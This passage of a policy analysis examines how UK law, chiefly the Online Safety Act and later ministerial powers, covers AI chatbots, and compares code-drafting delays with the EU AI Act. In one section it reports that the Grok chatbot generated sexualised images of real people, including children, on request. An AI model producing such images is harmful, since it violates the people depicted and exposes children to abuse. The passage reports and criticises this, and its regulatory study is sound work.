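An AI bill would probably attract additions in the same way, because even a bill mostly about other things attracted an amendment on AI. The Data (Use and Access) Bill, introduced in October 2024, covered areas such as data sharing, digital identity checks and the data protection regulator. Baroness Kidron, a film director and independent peer who had also worked on the Online Safety Bill, proposed requiring AI companies to disclose which copyright works they had used to train their models. The Lords voted for versions of her amendment several times in May and June 2025, and the Commons removed them each time. Ministers said that it was the wrong bill for the subject and that they were still considering the results of a copyright consultation. The Lords gave way after about a month, and the government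 agreed to publish a report and an economic assessment.

Kidron lost, but the same bill did include another AI measure, which made it a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, including with AI. Earlier law had covered only sharing such images. According to Mondaq (2026), the offence took effect on 6 February 2026, more than seven months after the bill became law and a month too late for the case that made this gap notorious.

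A bill about data attracted a month-long fight over copyright in music and books, so a bill with "artificial intelligence" in its title would attract many more disputes. Copyright would come up again, probably followed by deepfakes, companion chatbots, job losses and the electricity that data centres use. Most of these are serious subjects, but Parliament could spend a year on them without deciding what a developer must do before releasing a dangerous model.

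### Three chatbots under the Act

In the bill's final stages, some of the people who had shaped it still feared "huge gaps", according to PoliticsHome's *Online Safety Bill Set To Pass But "Huge Gaps" Could Remain*. AI turned out to be one of them, though the drafters had considered it. Section 55 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* treats content that a user makes with an automated tool as the user's own. It also treats a bot as a user if the bot interacts with other people's posts and the provider doesn't control it. In 2024 the internet lawyer Graham Smith, in *Does the UK Online Safety Act regulate AI?*, called the duties "technology neutral" for that reason. If a user posts a fake image, the platform has the same duties whether the user drew it or generated it with AI.

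The gap arises earlier, in deciding whether the Act covers a service at all. The Act defines user-to-user and search services by what they let people do, and only its rules on pornography depend on what a service publishes. How a chatbot fits these definitions depends on where it is deployed and what it is connected to.

If a user asks a chatbot inside a social network for a fake intimate picture of a colleague and posts the result, the duties to prevent and remove illegal content apply, because the network is a user-to-user service and the picture is user-generated content. It is less clear whether those duties apply when the chatbot posts the picture itself in a public reply. The law firm Taylor Wessing argues that the output of an account the provider controls is not user-generated content, whether a person or a machine runs the account. But the person who asked for the picture was arguably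 applying an automated tool, which would make it that person's content under section 55. The Act's wording gives some support to both readings.

A standalone chatbot is not a user-to-user service, because the user talks to it in its own app and nobody else sees the conversation. If it also does not search the web, the Act applies only if it can produce pornography. In that case, the provider must use effective age checks but has no duty under the Act to prevent illegal output.

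Small design choices can bring a chatbot within the Act. Under section 3, a service is user-to-user if it has a feature that lets users share content, even if nobody uses the feature. Adding a group chat can therefore be enough, and so can letting users publish their own chatbots for others to talk to, as Character.AI does. Ofcom went further in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), saying that anything these user-made chatbots produce counts as user-generated content. Cody Rei-Anderson, a law lecturer at Edinburgh Napier University, doubts this in *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (2026), because the Act's illegal content duties cover only content that another user may encounter, and other users do not encounter a private chat. On that reading, the Act would cover the company but not harmful private conversations with its chatbots.

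The third case is a chatbot that searches the web before it answers. Section 229 counts any tool that can search more than one website or database as a search engine, and in its letter Ofcom treated chatbots that return live results as search services. But the section excludes a search engine that belongs to someone who does not control the rest of the service. Many chatbots may rely on another company's search engine, and Taylor Wessing thinks it is unclear whether their providers control it in the sense the Act requires.

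The lawyers also disagree about which chatbot answers would count as search results. The Act defines these as content presented in response to a search request "made by the user". Rei-Anderson notes that the chatbot, rather than the user, may be the one making the request, and he thinks the duties reach at most what the chatbot found through its search. Taylor Wessing reads the definition more broadly and says it is not limited to copies of other people's pages. Under the narrow reading, the Act could cover only the parts of an answer that the model had looked up. MLex reported that an Ofcom official has accepted that chatbots such as ChatGPT occupy a grey area.

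Even when the Act clearly applies, content is illegal only if it amounts to an offence, and many offences require intent. Taylor Wessing finds nothing in the Act that expressly settles whose intent counts when a model writes the words.

### What happened with Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the sister company of the social network X, and is available both inside X and as a separate service. In early January 2026, reports spread that people were using the Grok account on X to make and share sexual images of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. X then announced restrictions on altering pictures of real people. Taylor Wessing (2026) noted reports that the restrictions applied to public posts but not to the Grok assistant within X, and that on 15 January people in the UK could still generate images of real people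 in swimwear.

On 3 February Ofcom (2026) said it could investigate whether X had assessed the risk of these images spreading on its network and had removed them quickly, but that it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service". Images that a chatbot creates without searching the internet fall within the Act only if they are pornographic or if users can share them with each other on the service.

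The criminal law also had a gap. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* pointed out that the offence of creating the images was not yet in force and was not a priority offence under the Act. Parliament had already legislated for the offence, but ministers did not bring it into force until three days after Ofcom's statement.

Ofcom's remaining way to act against xAI was through the pornography duties, which were added in 2022. These apply to internet services generally, whether or not users can share content, so Ofcom could consider whether standalone Grok had proper age checks. The duties had already worked against another AI company. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* mentions a fine for missing age checks on a "nudification" site, which uses AI to undress people in photographs. The pornography duties looked like scope creep in 2022 but turned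 out to be the part of the Act that handled standalone AI services best, though age checks don't protect the people in the photographs.

The government had public warning of the gap before a scandal made it a political problem. The Star's *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns* (2025) reported an April 2025 complaint by Andy Burrows, who runs the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity set up in memory of Molly Russell. He said Ofcom had repeatedly declined to say whether chatbots could trigger the illegal content duties. On 18 December 2025, less than three weeks before it contacted X, Ofcom published *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), which set out the three conditions that put a chatbot outside the Act.

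Ministers called the gap a loophole and announced in mid-February that they would use the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already in the Lords, to take a power to close it. They were again adding an AI measure to a bill about something else. Rei-Anderson thinks "loophole" understates the problem, because Parliament built the Act to limit the spread of harmful content between people. A chatbot can do harm without anything spreading, by making an image or by what it says to one lonely user. Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer, similarly said in Pinsent Masons' *'Tailored rules' for AI chatbots 'would add to Online Safety Act complexity'* that rules written for social media and search would probably not fit chatbots, which would need their own.

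They seem to be right about the duties, because a duty to take content down quickly achieves little when only the person who asked for the content has seen it. Bringing chatbots within the Act is still useful, because Ofcom could then demand information from their providers and ask how they had assessed the risks.

According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, the case was still open after nine months, and Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding. It had narrowed the case to illegal content after X fixed a flaw in its age checks.

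### How should an AI law define who it covers?

The bill grew because campaigners asked for it to cover more harms and ministers added them to a list. It still missed chatbots because, apart from the pornography rules, few people succeeded in changing which kinds of service the list applied to. An AI bill will also have to define what it covers, and could do so in at least five ways: by function, company size, training compute, capability or effect.

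Defining a law's scope by what a service does is the clearest way to tell companies whether they are covered when the law passes, but the Grok case suggests that such definitions become outdated. They can also cover far too much. The government estimates that the Act covers at least 100,000 services, including many small ones, yet the most widely used chatbots are only partly covered. A law about "chatbots" would repeat the mistake, because AI companies already sell agents that carry out tasks with little conversation. It would also miss models that developers use only inside their own companies.

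Company size is easy to check from accounts or user numbers. During the Lords debates, Baroness Fox proposed limiting the Online Safety Bill to services with at least one million monthly UK users, according to a UK Parliament amendment list. Parliament did not adopt this limit, which would have spared small forums a lot of paperwork. But Rei-Anderson notes that Ofcom's early enforcement focused on pornography sites, suicide forums and the message board 4chan, some of which would probably have been exempt. A size test could leave a similar gap in AI, where a small company can run a powerful open-weight model that somebody else trained. It may still suit duties that are expensive to meet. California's 2025 frontier AI law reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

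Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the most common threshold in laws on frontier AI. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and California's threshold is 10^26. Compute has a practical advantage over the other definitions because a developer can estimate it before training and so know whether the law will apply.

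But the link between compute and danger weakens as methods improve. If developers need half as much compute each year to reach a given capability, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 three years from now. It would be just as dangerous but fall well below California's threshold. Larger budgets would also push many ordinary models above it. A compute threshold written into a statute would need regular revision, and the Online Safety Act took six years to pass.

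Capability is closer to what people worry about, such as whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or can break into computer networks without supervision. A definition based on it would remain relevant even if training methods changed completely. But capability is hard to measure. A regulator can test for it only once the model exists, tests go out of date, and the result depends on how hard the tester tries. Developers would also have to give testers access, which in the UK they now do voluntarily. If a capability test alone decided who was covered, a company could avoid the law by not testing its models.

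The last option is to define scope by effect, covering any service or model that creates a serious risk of harm. Under the Act, a risk of significant harm to people in the UK can already bring a foreign service into scope, but only if it is a user-to-user or search service. An amendment from Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones would have gone further, covering any internet service that children were likely to use and that enabled or promoted harm to them, whatever its function. It did not become law in that form. If it had, Ofcom would probably have had a basis for acting on companion chatbots without new legislation.

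Fava's argument supports this approach, since he thinks laws built on objectives are much less likely to fall behind technology than laws built on detailed rules. But the objection that ministers gave the joint committee in 2022 applies here too. They warned of uncertainty, legal challenges and delay. A developer cannot easily tell in advance whether its model "creates a serious risk", and the companies with the most to lose would argue about it in court. An effect test could also cover much more than intended. Rei-Anderson doubts, for example, that Hugging Face, a site that hosts models for other people to download, could assess the risks of every one.

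Frontier AI legislation probably needs to combine two of these definitions, compute and capability. A compute threshold could decide which developers must notify a regulator and submit to testing, because compute is known early and is hard to dispute. Capability could then decide which models carry the heavier duties. Developers could not avoid the law by declining to test, and a large but harmless model would bring its developer few duties beyond notification and testing. The regulator would also need the power to bring in a model below the threshold on evidence of dangerous capabilities. The threshold would still go out of date, so somebody would need the authority to change it without another Act.

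## What happened when the detail was left to Ofcom's codes?

Under section 51 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, each of the main safety duties applies only from the day Ofcom's first code of practice on the subject comes into force. Companies therefore knew what Ofcom expected before it could punish them. But the duties could not take effect until Ofcom had finished drafting, which took almost 17 months from the day the Act became law for illegal content and 21 months for the protection of children.

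### How Ofcom made the first codes

Ofcom begins by asking companies, charities and researchers how common a harm is, what reduces it and what the measures would cost. The Act requires an impact assessment for each code that covers the effect on small businesses. The consultation and the parliamentary stages follow.

| Step | Illegal content codes | Children's codes |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom asks for evidence | July 2022 | January 2023 |
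| Ofcom consults on a draft | 9 November 2023 to 23 February 2024 | 8 May to 17 July 2024 |
| Ofcom finishes the text | 16 December 2024 | 24 April 2025 |
| The codes take effect | 17 March 2025 | 25 July 2025 |

Ofcom started quickly, collecting evidence while the bill was still in the Commons and opening the illegal content consultation two weeks after Royal Assent. The consultation lasted 15 weeks. Ofcom then spent almost ten months, more than half of the total delay, working through the responses and revising the text. It sent the codes to the Secretary of State on 16 December 2024 (Ofcom, *Draft Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services*, 2025), and they took effect three months later. Companies had to finish their first illegal content risk assessments by 16 March 2025 (Ofcom, *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026*, 2026), the day before the codes took effect.

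Ofcom had also been preparing for about four years before Royal Assent. In a witness statement to the Southport Inquiry (2025), the public inquiry into the fatal stabbing of three girls in 2024, the director who led the work on the first codes described six years of work on online safety regulation and a large part in Ofcom's discussions with the government about drafting the Act. An established regulator took seventeen months even after that preparation, so a new AI regulator would probably need longer unless it started work while its bill was still in Parliament.

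Parliament had little influence on the codes' content. In May 2025 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, tabled a motion regretting the children's codes, partly because he thought Ofcom had not dealt adequately with feedback from civil society and victims' groups. The Lords did not debate it until the end of October, when the codes had been in force for three months (Hansard, *Motion to Regret*, 2025). A regret motion cannot block a code. To stop one measure, peers would have had to reject the whole code, which would have delayed its other protections.

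Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, defended the time spent on drafting before MPs on 20 October 2026. "Until you have the code you cannot measure the response against it," he said, and without that Ofcom cannot get to enforcement (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He said Ofcom now had 450 new people working on online safety and had written "something like nine major pieces of codes" in a year and a half. The nine seems to include guidance or amendments, since Ofcom had issued only two codes on illegal content and two on children.

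Three years after Royal Assent, parts of the Act are still not in force, including extra duties on the largest platforms. Those duties depend on a register of those platforms and another round of codes. In September 2026 the Communications and Digital Committee planned to ask Ofcom's executives when the remaining parts would be fully operational, and noted that critics had called Ofcom's approach "slow" and "reactive". Ministers have meanwhile given Ofcom more to do. In a June 2026 letter to the government (Griffiths, 2026, *Letter from Oliver Griffiths to Ollie Ilott*), an Ofcom director said Ofcom was already working on changes from the Crime and Policing Act 2026 when ministers announced further policies.

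Updating a code takes a long time too. In mid-2025 Ofcom consulted on further measures, including steps to stop illegal content going viral and tackle harms at source, according to the law firm Bates Wells (2025). The resulting amendments reached Parliament only in November 2026. This round of changes will have taken about as long as the first codes did, even though a code is easier to change than a statute.

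Even the much smaller change for cyberflashing was slow. The stronger duty began in January 2026, but Ofcom did not consult on the change until March, according to its *New priority offences serious self harm and cyberflashing*.

### How a safe harbour can become a ceiling

The safe harbour in section 49 is useful to companies, but it can also leave them with no legal reason to do more than follow the code.

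A hypothetical dating app with two million UK users might find in its own risk assessment that most unwanted pictures arrive within an hour of two people matching, and that blocking pictures until both agree to receive them would prevent most of the problem. If the code contains no such measure for a service of that size, the app can skip it, and section 49 still treats the app as compliant if it takes the measures that the code does recommend.

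In February 2025, shortly before the first codes took effect, a group of charities complained that a risk can stay active until Ofcom identifies a measure for it, even if a company's assessment has confirmed the risk (5Rights Foundation, *Joint Civil Society Briefing Implementation of the Online Safety Act*, 2025). Ofcom had explained that it could recommend only measures it had assessed for impact and found proportionate. The charities replied that Ofcom had not applied this standard consistently, because parts of its draft children's code rested on limited evidence or set no precise requirement.

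Ofcom's caution is understandable, since companies can challenge badly supported measures in court. But the standard of evidence can become circular, because the best evidence that a measure works often comes from a company that has tried it, and the safe harbour gives companies less reason to try measures that aren't already in the code.

Companies also influence which of the code's measures apply to them, because many depend on how a company rates its own risks. Ofcom reviewed the first risk assessments in December 2025. According to techUK's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector* (2025), no service had rated itself as high risk for exposing children to suicide or self-harm content. Many providers had not named a senior person responsible for the assessment, and they often gave little attention to risks from a service's design, such as algorithms that make harmful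 content more visible. Ofcom can challenge a low rating, but it must first find the rating and show that it is wrong.

Outsiders can't easily check tech companies' risk assessments. LBC's *Ofcom 'refused commissioner's requests to see tech companies' risk assessments'* reports that Dame Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, told peers that Ofcom had refused to let her see the assessments and had said it would try to stop her using her statutory powers to get them. Ofcom replied that the law restricts what it can disclose about businesses. It also said its action had improved the assessments, "ensuring that tech companies must implement all measures necessary to address the risks identified". That is a higher standard than following the code, and it is unclear how Ofcom would enforce it against a company that had followed every relevant measure and could rely on section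 49.

Late in the bill's passage, the government added an opening clause with a broader aim, under which providers must make services "safe by design", as the Online Safety Act Network's *Annex B illegal harms analysis supporting evidence* explains. In December 2024, 5Rights Foundation complained in *Holes not fixed* that the final illegal content code still fell short of this. But an aim in section 1 carries little weight against a specific rule in section 49 about what counts as compliance. If Parliament wanted companies to go beyond the code, it needed to say so in the safe harbour itself, for example by withholding protection where a company's own assessment shows a serious risk that the code does not address.

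There are good reasons to keep some kind of safe harbour. It lets a small forum comply without hiring a lawyer, makes the regulator publish its demands before punishing anyone, and makes companies less tempted to delete lawful posts. The codes also seem to have made many companies do more than they did before, so they set a minimum for the worst services even where they limit what the better ones do.

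### The argument over Ofcom's reading of the Act

When people involved in making the Act gave evidence to the Communications and Digital Committee on 3 November 2026, three of them argued that Ofcom was using it too cautiously. Sir Jeremy Wright, the former Secretary of State, said the Act "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take". He accepted that the legislation was imperfect but thought Ofcom could use it more effectively.

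Lorna Woods, one of the academics who developed the duty of care, said she had made assumptions about how far Ofcom would go "without an explicit steer in the legislation", and now thought they might have been wrong. The codes contain a lot about taking down illegal content and about highly effective age checks, both of which the Act names explicitly. The rest of the duty was broad by design, and Woods suggested that Ofcom may have been "at sea" with it.

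Damian Collins, who chaired the joint committee on the draft bill, said Ofcom had told the peers in writing that platforms have no proactive obligation to scan for illegal content. Collins thinks this contradicts the duty in section 10 to prevent people from encountering priority illegal content. He accepted that Parliament did not require perfection, but said it expected companies to look for illegal content and act on it rather than wait for a complaint. He pointed to Canada's new online safety bill, which expressly states that platforms have no duty to scan. The British Act contains no such general exemption.

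Collins has the better reading of the word "prevent", since it is hard for a platform to prevent people from seeing material it hasn't looked for. Ofcom can reasonably reply that section 10 requires only proportionate measures, and that the Act restricts what it can recommend in this area. A code cannot, for example, recommend technology that analyses the content of private messages. The practical gap may be narrowing, because the amendments that ministers laid two weeks after the hearing include a code on technology that looks for illegal material. But if platforms had a duty to look for such material all along, as Collins believes, then for almost two years the safe harbour has shielded companies that did little to meet it.

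All three witnesses have an interest in blaming the regulator rather than the text of the Act. Ofcom's main defence is that its opponents can afford to fight it in court. Cheshire told MPs that Meta had sued Ofcom three times, and that Ofcom's head of legal was in court that week as one of two lawyers against 50 from Meta, TikTok and X. He said Ofcom would not "take stupid risk profiles on key legal cases". Ofcom has also warned that it could be "absolutely clobbered legally by deep-pocketed individuals and firms", according to Eastern Eye's *Ofcom raises concerns over social media algorithms*.

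That explanation fits what Woods noticed. A regulator that expects a lawsuit over every measure will put most effort into those it can defend by pointing to a particular line of the statute. The drafters left the duty broad so that it would keep up with technology, but Ofcom seems to have found the broad parts the hardest to use. An AI regulator would face companies with even more money, so legislators probably need to name the most important duties in the AI statute.

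### Did children see less harmful content?

The Act requires Ofcom to report on content harmful to children at least every three years, and the first report was due by 26 October 2026, according to Ofcom's *Call for evidence* (2026). Ofcom's *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), published four days before the deadline, found no significant change in the proportion of children who encountered harmful content in the nine months after the children's duties took effect. Ofcom called this "concerning".

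In the four weeks before a survey reported in Nation.Cymru's *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK*, 49 percent of children aged 11 to 17 had seen hateful content, 23 percent had seen content about eating disorders and 14 percent had seen content about suicide or self-harm.

Much of the evidence comes from a repeated survey. A research company contacts parents through online panels and, with their consent, interviews their children. Secondary school pupils see a list of about 20 kinds of harmful content and say which they have come across in the past four weeks. Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026), published in May, gives the clearest before-and-after figures. It compares 1,396 children interviewed in spring 2025 with 1,625 interviewed that November and December, only about four months after the duties began.

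| What children aged 11 to 17 said about the past four weeks | Before the duties | Four months after |
|---|---|---|
| Saw at least one kind of harmful content on the list | 70% | 73% |
| Saw the most harmful kinds (suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or pornography) | 30% | 31% |
| Saw bullying content | 58% | 62% |
| Saw something inappropriate that upset or scared them, or made them uncomfortable | 29% | 24% |

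Small differences could be due to chance. Ofcom's *Children's Online Safety Tracker (COST) Wave 2*, the survey's technical report, puts the smallest statistically significant change at about 3.5 percentage points for figures near 30 or 70 percent. The rise from 70 to 73 percent is therefore not significant, while the rise in bullying content is just large enough to be. The survey could easily miss an improvement of one or two points, but it would probably have detected a ten-point fall.

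The fall in the last row is the most encouraging result in the table. Ofcom thinks it might reflect a decline in the worst material but advises caution, because children may not accurately remember what they saw or how it made them feel.

A real improvement might not show up in the main figure. A child who saw one harmful post in four weeks counts the same as a child who saw a hundred, so exposure could fall a lot without changing the percentage. The survey also has no comparison group of children whose platforms had no new duties. If harmful content was increasing anyway, as Wright suggested, an unchanged figure could mean that the duties were working. Ofcom's nine months also ended before it stepped up pressure on Facebook, YouTube, Snap, Roblox and TikTok in spring 2026.

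The overall figure also combines platforms with different trends. Among children who had seen the most harmful kinds of content, the share who had seen it on TikTok rose from 35 to 42 percent, while YouTube's share fell from 32 to 25 percent and Facebook's from 30 to 23 percent. Ofcom opened an investigation into TikTok in July 2026.

The codes did not quickly produce the result Parliament wanted. Platforms are supposed to prevent children from seeing the most harmful kinds of content, but almost a third of children still said they had seen some. The charity Internet Matters also found in its own review that there had been some positive change but that some children continued to encounter harm.

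Companies responded to the codes, at least on age checks. Between July and December 2025 they completed more than 69 million checks across a sample of 32 services, 23 times as many as in the previous six months, according to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance*. But the personal feed, where an algorithm chooses what a child sees next, was still the most common route to harmful content, accounting for 37 percent of cases before the duties took effect and 35 percent after.

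This gives Woods's argument some support, because companies greatly expanded one of the measures the Act names while a design problem barely changed. It doesn't prove that bolder codes would have done better. The children's code also asks companies to change their algorithms, so the weakness may be in enforcement rather than drafting. Ofcom did not plan to ask the largest platforms how they configure their feeds until early 2026, half a year after the measure took effect.

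In June 2026, before the nine-month result, the technology secretary announced a ban on social media companies offering their services to under-16s (Kendall (2026), *June progress statement*). The announcement followed a consultation that drew more than 116,000 responses. The ban should start in spring 2027 and exclude messaging services such as WhatsApp. Such an age limit belongs on the list of dos and don'ts that Wright had rejected in favour of a duty of care. Ministers announced it less than a year after the children's duties began, which suggests that politicians may not give a slow, flexible system much time to show results.

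### What the same delay would mean for AI

An AI law that left its detail to codes could face the same 16.7-month gap between Royal Assent and enforceable duties. One way to estimate how much AI would change in that time is to use the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

METR, an American research organisation that runs these tests, estimated in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026, AISI estimated a shorter doubling time of 4.2 months, using METR's data for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. In June, the AI company Anthropic estimated roughly four months.

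The duties began 16.7 months after the law passed. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows about fivefold over that delay (about 2.4 doublings). If it doubles every four months, it grows about 18-fold (about 4.2 doublings). So if the best model could do a one-hour task when the law passed, the best model when the duties began could do a five-hour task on the slow estimate or an 18-hour task on the fast one.

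AI progressed at close to the fast estimate while Ofcom was writing its first codes. GPT-4 was the leading model when the Online Safety Act passed, and its time horizon was 3.5 minutes, according to METR's revised figures from January 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released shortly before the illegal content duties began, had a horizon of 60 minutes, 17 times as long. This comparison slightly overstates the speed, because GPT-4 had already been out for seven months when the Act passed.

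METR's tasks are mostly software work, and a model that succeeds half the time is not reliable. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the 18-hour figure is beyond what it can measure well. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its models improve quickly, and nobody knows whether the trend will continue. A longer time horizon does not necessarily mean more danger, although the two are closely connected for some risks, such as a model breaking into computer networks without supervision.

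The delay would matter most for a code that required specific tests. Suppose the regulator consulted on a rule that developers must check whether a model can carry out a one-hour network intrusion on its own, because that was the hardest task the best models could do. By the time the rule took effect, every leading model might pass easily, and the test would no longer separate the dangerous models from the rest. The regulator would then have to amend the code, and if that took as long as Ofcom's second round, the new test would be out of date as well.

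A code could instead require developers to test against the hardest relevant tasks available at the time. That requirement would go out of date much more slowly, but it would give companies less certainty. The developer and the regulator could disagree about which tasks were hardest or whether the developer had tried hard enough, and a safe harbour is less useful to a company that cannot tell in advance whether it qualifies.

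Careful companies could also use the delay to prepare, since Ofcom's draft was available from November 2023. But the companies that cause the most concern are less likely to act on a draft, and in AI, an open-weight model released during such a gap stays available after the duties begin.

### How the EU wrote its code for AI

The EU had a similar task under its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models are brief. For example, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a code of practice explains how they can do this.

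| | Ofcom's illegal content codes | EU code for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | The regulator | Independent experts appointed by the European Commission's AI Office |
| From the law to the final text | Almost 14 months | Just over 11 months |
| From the law to the first duties | Almost 17 months | 12 months |
| From the law to the power to fine | Almost 17 months | 24 months |
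| Legal effect | A company that takes the measures is treated as complying | A company can use the code to show that it complies |

The drafting began at the end of September 2024 and took just over nine months. Thirteen experts chaired or co-chaired the working groups, and about a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups could comment on three drafts. The experts published the final version on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline of 2 May.

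The duties still began on 2 August 2025, because the EU had written that date into the law. Under the British approach, by contrast, an unfinished code delays the duty. The Commission could also have written common rules itself if the EU code was late or inadequate. But developers had only about three weeks between the code's final text and the start of the duties.

The EU code offers a weaker safe harbour. Developers who sign it can use it to show compliance, but the AI Act reserves a formal presumption of compliance for later technical standards. A developer can also refuse to sign and show by other means that it meets the duties. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Most of the other leading American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the whole code.

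The safety chapter also relies less on fixed measures than Ofcom's codes do. It names four risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the developer decides in advance what level of risk would be unacceptable, tests its model with state-of-the-art methods, and reports to the AI Office. This makes the code less likely to go out of date before it takes effect. But developers set their own limits, much as social media companies rated their own risks, so an optimistic company could likewise judge itself safe.

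It is too early to compare results, because the Commission's powers to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines under these rules began only on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The EU brought its duties into force five months faster than Britain but took seven months longer to gain the power to enforce them. Over the EU's 24-month wait for that power, the time horizon of AI models would grow about 11-fold on the slow estimate and 64-fold on the fast one.

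## What powers did ministers get to change the rules later?

Ofcom writes the codes, but the 2023 Act lets ministers order changes to a draft code, set priorities for Ofcom, and use regulations to change some of the Act's lists and thresholds. In April 2026 Parliament gave ministers much broader powers, which let them amend the Act itself to deal with AI-generated content and children's access to online services. Ministers have since asked for a power over incidents involving AI agents, in a cyber security bill that had not become law by 1 December 2026.

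### The powers in the 2023 Act

The most disputed power, in the bill as introduced in March 2022, let the Secretary of State direct Ofcom to modify a draft code for reasons of public policy, which could mean almost anything. Critics, including the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, argued that this threatened Ofcom's independence. A minister could use it to influence how platforms treated lawful speech, and a platform that disliked a draft could lobby the minister to change it. The government replied that elected ministers should have a say on matters where they know more than a regulator, such as national security.

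Ministers accepted limits on the power in stages. In July 2022 they promised to use it only in exceptional circumstances and replaced "public policy" with a list of grounds, which still included economic policy and burdens on business. They dropped those two grounds in 2023 under pressure in the Lords. Section 44 now generally requires exceptional reasons relating to national security, public safety, public health or relations with a foreign government. Ministers can't direct Ofcom to include a particular measure, and they normally have to give reasons for a direction. In most cases, both Houses must then approve the modified code, whereas an ordinary code goes through unless one of them rejects it. Ministers did not use the power on Ofcom's first codes.

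The same wording would restrain ministers much less in an AI law. Most of a social media code has little to do with national security, but cyberattacks and biological weapons would be among the main subjects of a frontier AI code. A minister could therefore claim national security grounds for changing almost any part of it. Section 44 also lets ministers withhold their reasons when giving them would harm national security, so outsiders might never learn why the code had changed.

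Ministers can also set out their strategic priorities for online safety in a formal statement. Ofcom must consider these priorities and explain what it will do in response, but it doesn't have to follow them. Ministers have to consult before issuing a statement, and either House can reject it. They normally can't amend it for five years unless there is a general election or a major change of policy. The first statement, in 2025, made safety by design a priority, after charities had complained that the first codes neglected it. At least in this case, a minister was pushing Ofcom in the direction campaigners wanted.

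The powers to change lists and thresholds have had the most practical effect so far. Ministers used one of them to make cyberflashing a priority offence. They can add an offence this way only if they think it appropriate because of how common the content is on regulated services, how much risk it poses to people in the UK, and how severe the harm would be. Before setting the thresholds for the largest services, ministers had to get advice from Ofcom, and they must explain any departure from it. Both powers change what a duty applies to without changing the duty itself.

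### The powers added in April 2026

Ministers could not use those powers to close the gap that left Ofcom unable to investigate standalone Grok, because adding offences to the list does not bring a new kind of service under the Act. In March 2026 the government proposed amendments to two bills already in Parliament, which became law at the end of April as the Crime and Policing Act 2026 and the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026. Both contain Henry VIII powers, which let ministers change an Act of Parliament by regulations.

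Under the Crime and Policing Act, a new section 216A lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. According to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026), the power applies to any internet service that can produce AI-generated content. It could therefore cover a chatbot that never searches the web and that nobody uses to share anything.

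The other Act adds section 214A, which lets ministers require particular services to keep out children below a chosen age. They can also order limits on particular features, such as curfews or caps on screen time. Separately, ministers can now change the age at which children can consent to companies using their personal data, currently 13, and can set different ages for different services.

Lorna Woods, the law professor who helped develop the duty of care, gave the best-known estimate of how much ministers could add. "It's basically [introducing] a third of the Online Safety Act," she told Yan (2026), in *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*. The estimate can only be rough because ministers haven't written the rules yet. Woods is a legal adviser to the Online Safety Act Network, which wants strong online safety rules, so she was unlikely to be objecting on the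 platforms' behalf.

The government wanted to act quickly because it had promised to "move fast to shut a legal loophole" after Grok. Owen Bennett, a former head of international online safety at Ofcom, told Yan that ministers were under heavy pressure to deliver, and local elections were weeks away. Woods thought ministers could instead have announced a strategy in the King's Speech, but that the legislative programme might already have been full.

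Critics mostly supported the policies and objected to the method. MPs and peers can propose line-by-line changes to a bill, but they can only vote yes or no on the whole text of regulations, and in April nobody could know how many sets of regulations would follow or what they would contain. Yan's interviewees also expected companies to find it easier to lobby a few ministers than hundreds of MPs. They thought, correctly, that companies would find the rules easier to challenge in court as well, because British courts can quash regulations but not an Act of Parliament. Ministers who use regulations to save time could therefore lose some of it in litigation, particularly against companies that have already sued Ofcom.

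Others thought the alarm excessive. Elena Abrusci, a law lecturer at Brunel University, told Yan that the approach was not dramatically new, since ministers could already expand the list of offences by regulations. Elena Martellozzo, a criminologist at Middlesex University, said the powers "aren't necessarily a blank cheque" because they concern specific harms. Martellozzo's point is fair, since section 216A states a purpose. Abrusci's comparison is weaker, because adding an offence applies an existing duty to one more crime, while the new powers let ministers decide which services have duties and what those duties are.

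The stated purpose also limits ministers less than it seems to, because they can widen the power without a new Act. Section 216A covers the use of AI to commit priority offences, and ministers can add to the list of those offences by regulations.

In other ways the power is too narrow. Because the bill is about crime, new rules on chatbots have to concern illegal activity, but Woods pointed out that chatbots also raise problems of mental health and addiction. "So you end up with a partial solution," she said. Section 214A covers some of these other problems for children, but an adult who becomes dependent on a companion chatbot that does nothing illegal would probably get no protection from either power.

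The two Acts are also hard to reconcile with what peers achieved in 2023. Section 44 still prevents a minister from telling Ofcom to put a particular measure in a code, but under section 214A a minister can skip the code and impose a measure such as a curfew directly.

### The under-16 restrictions

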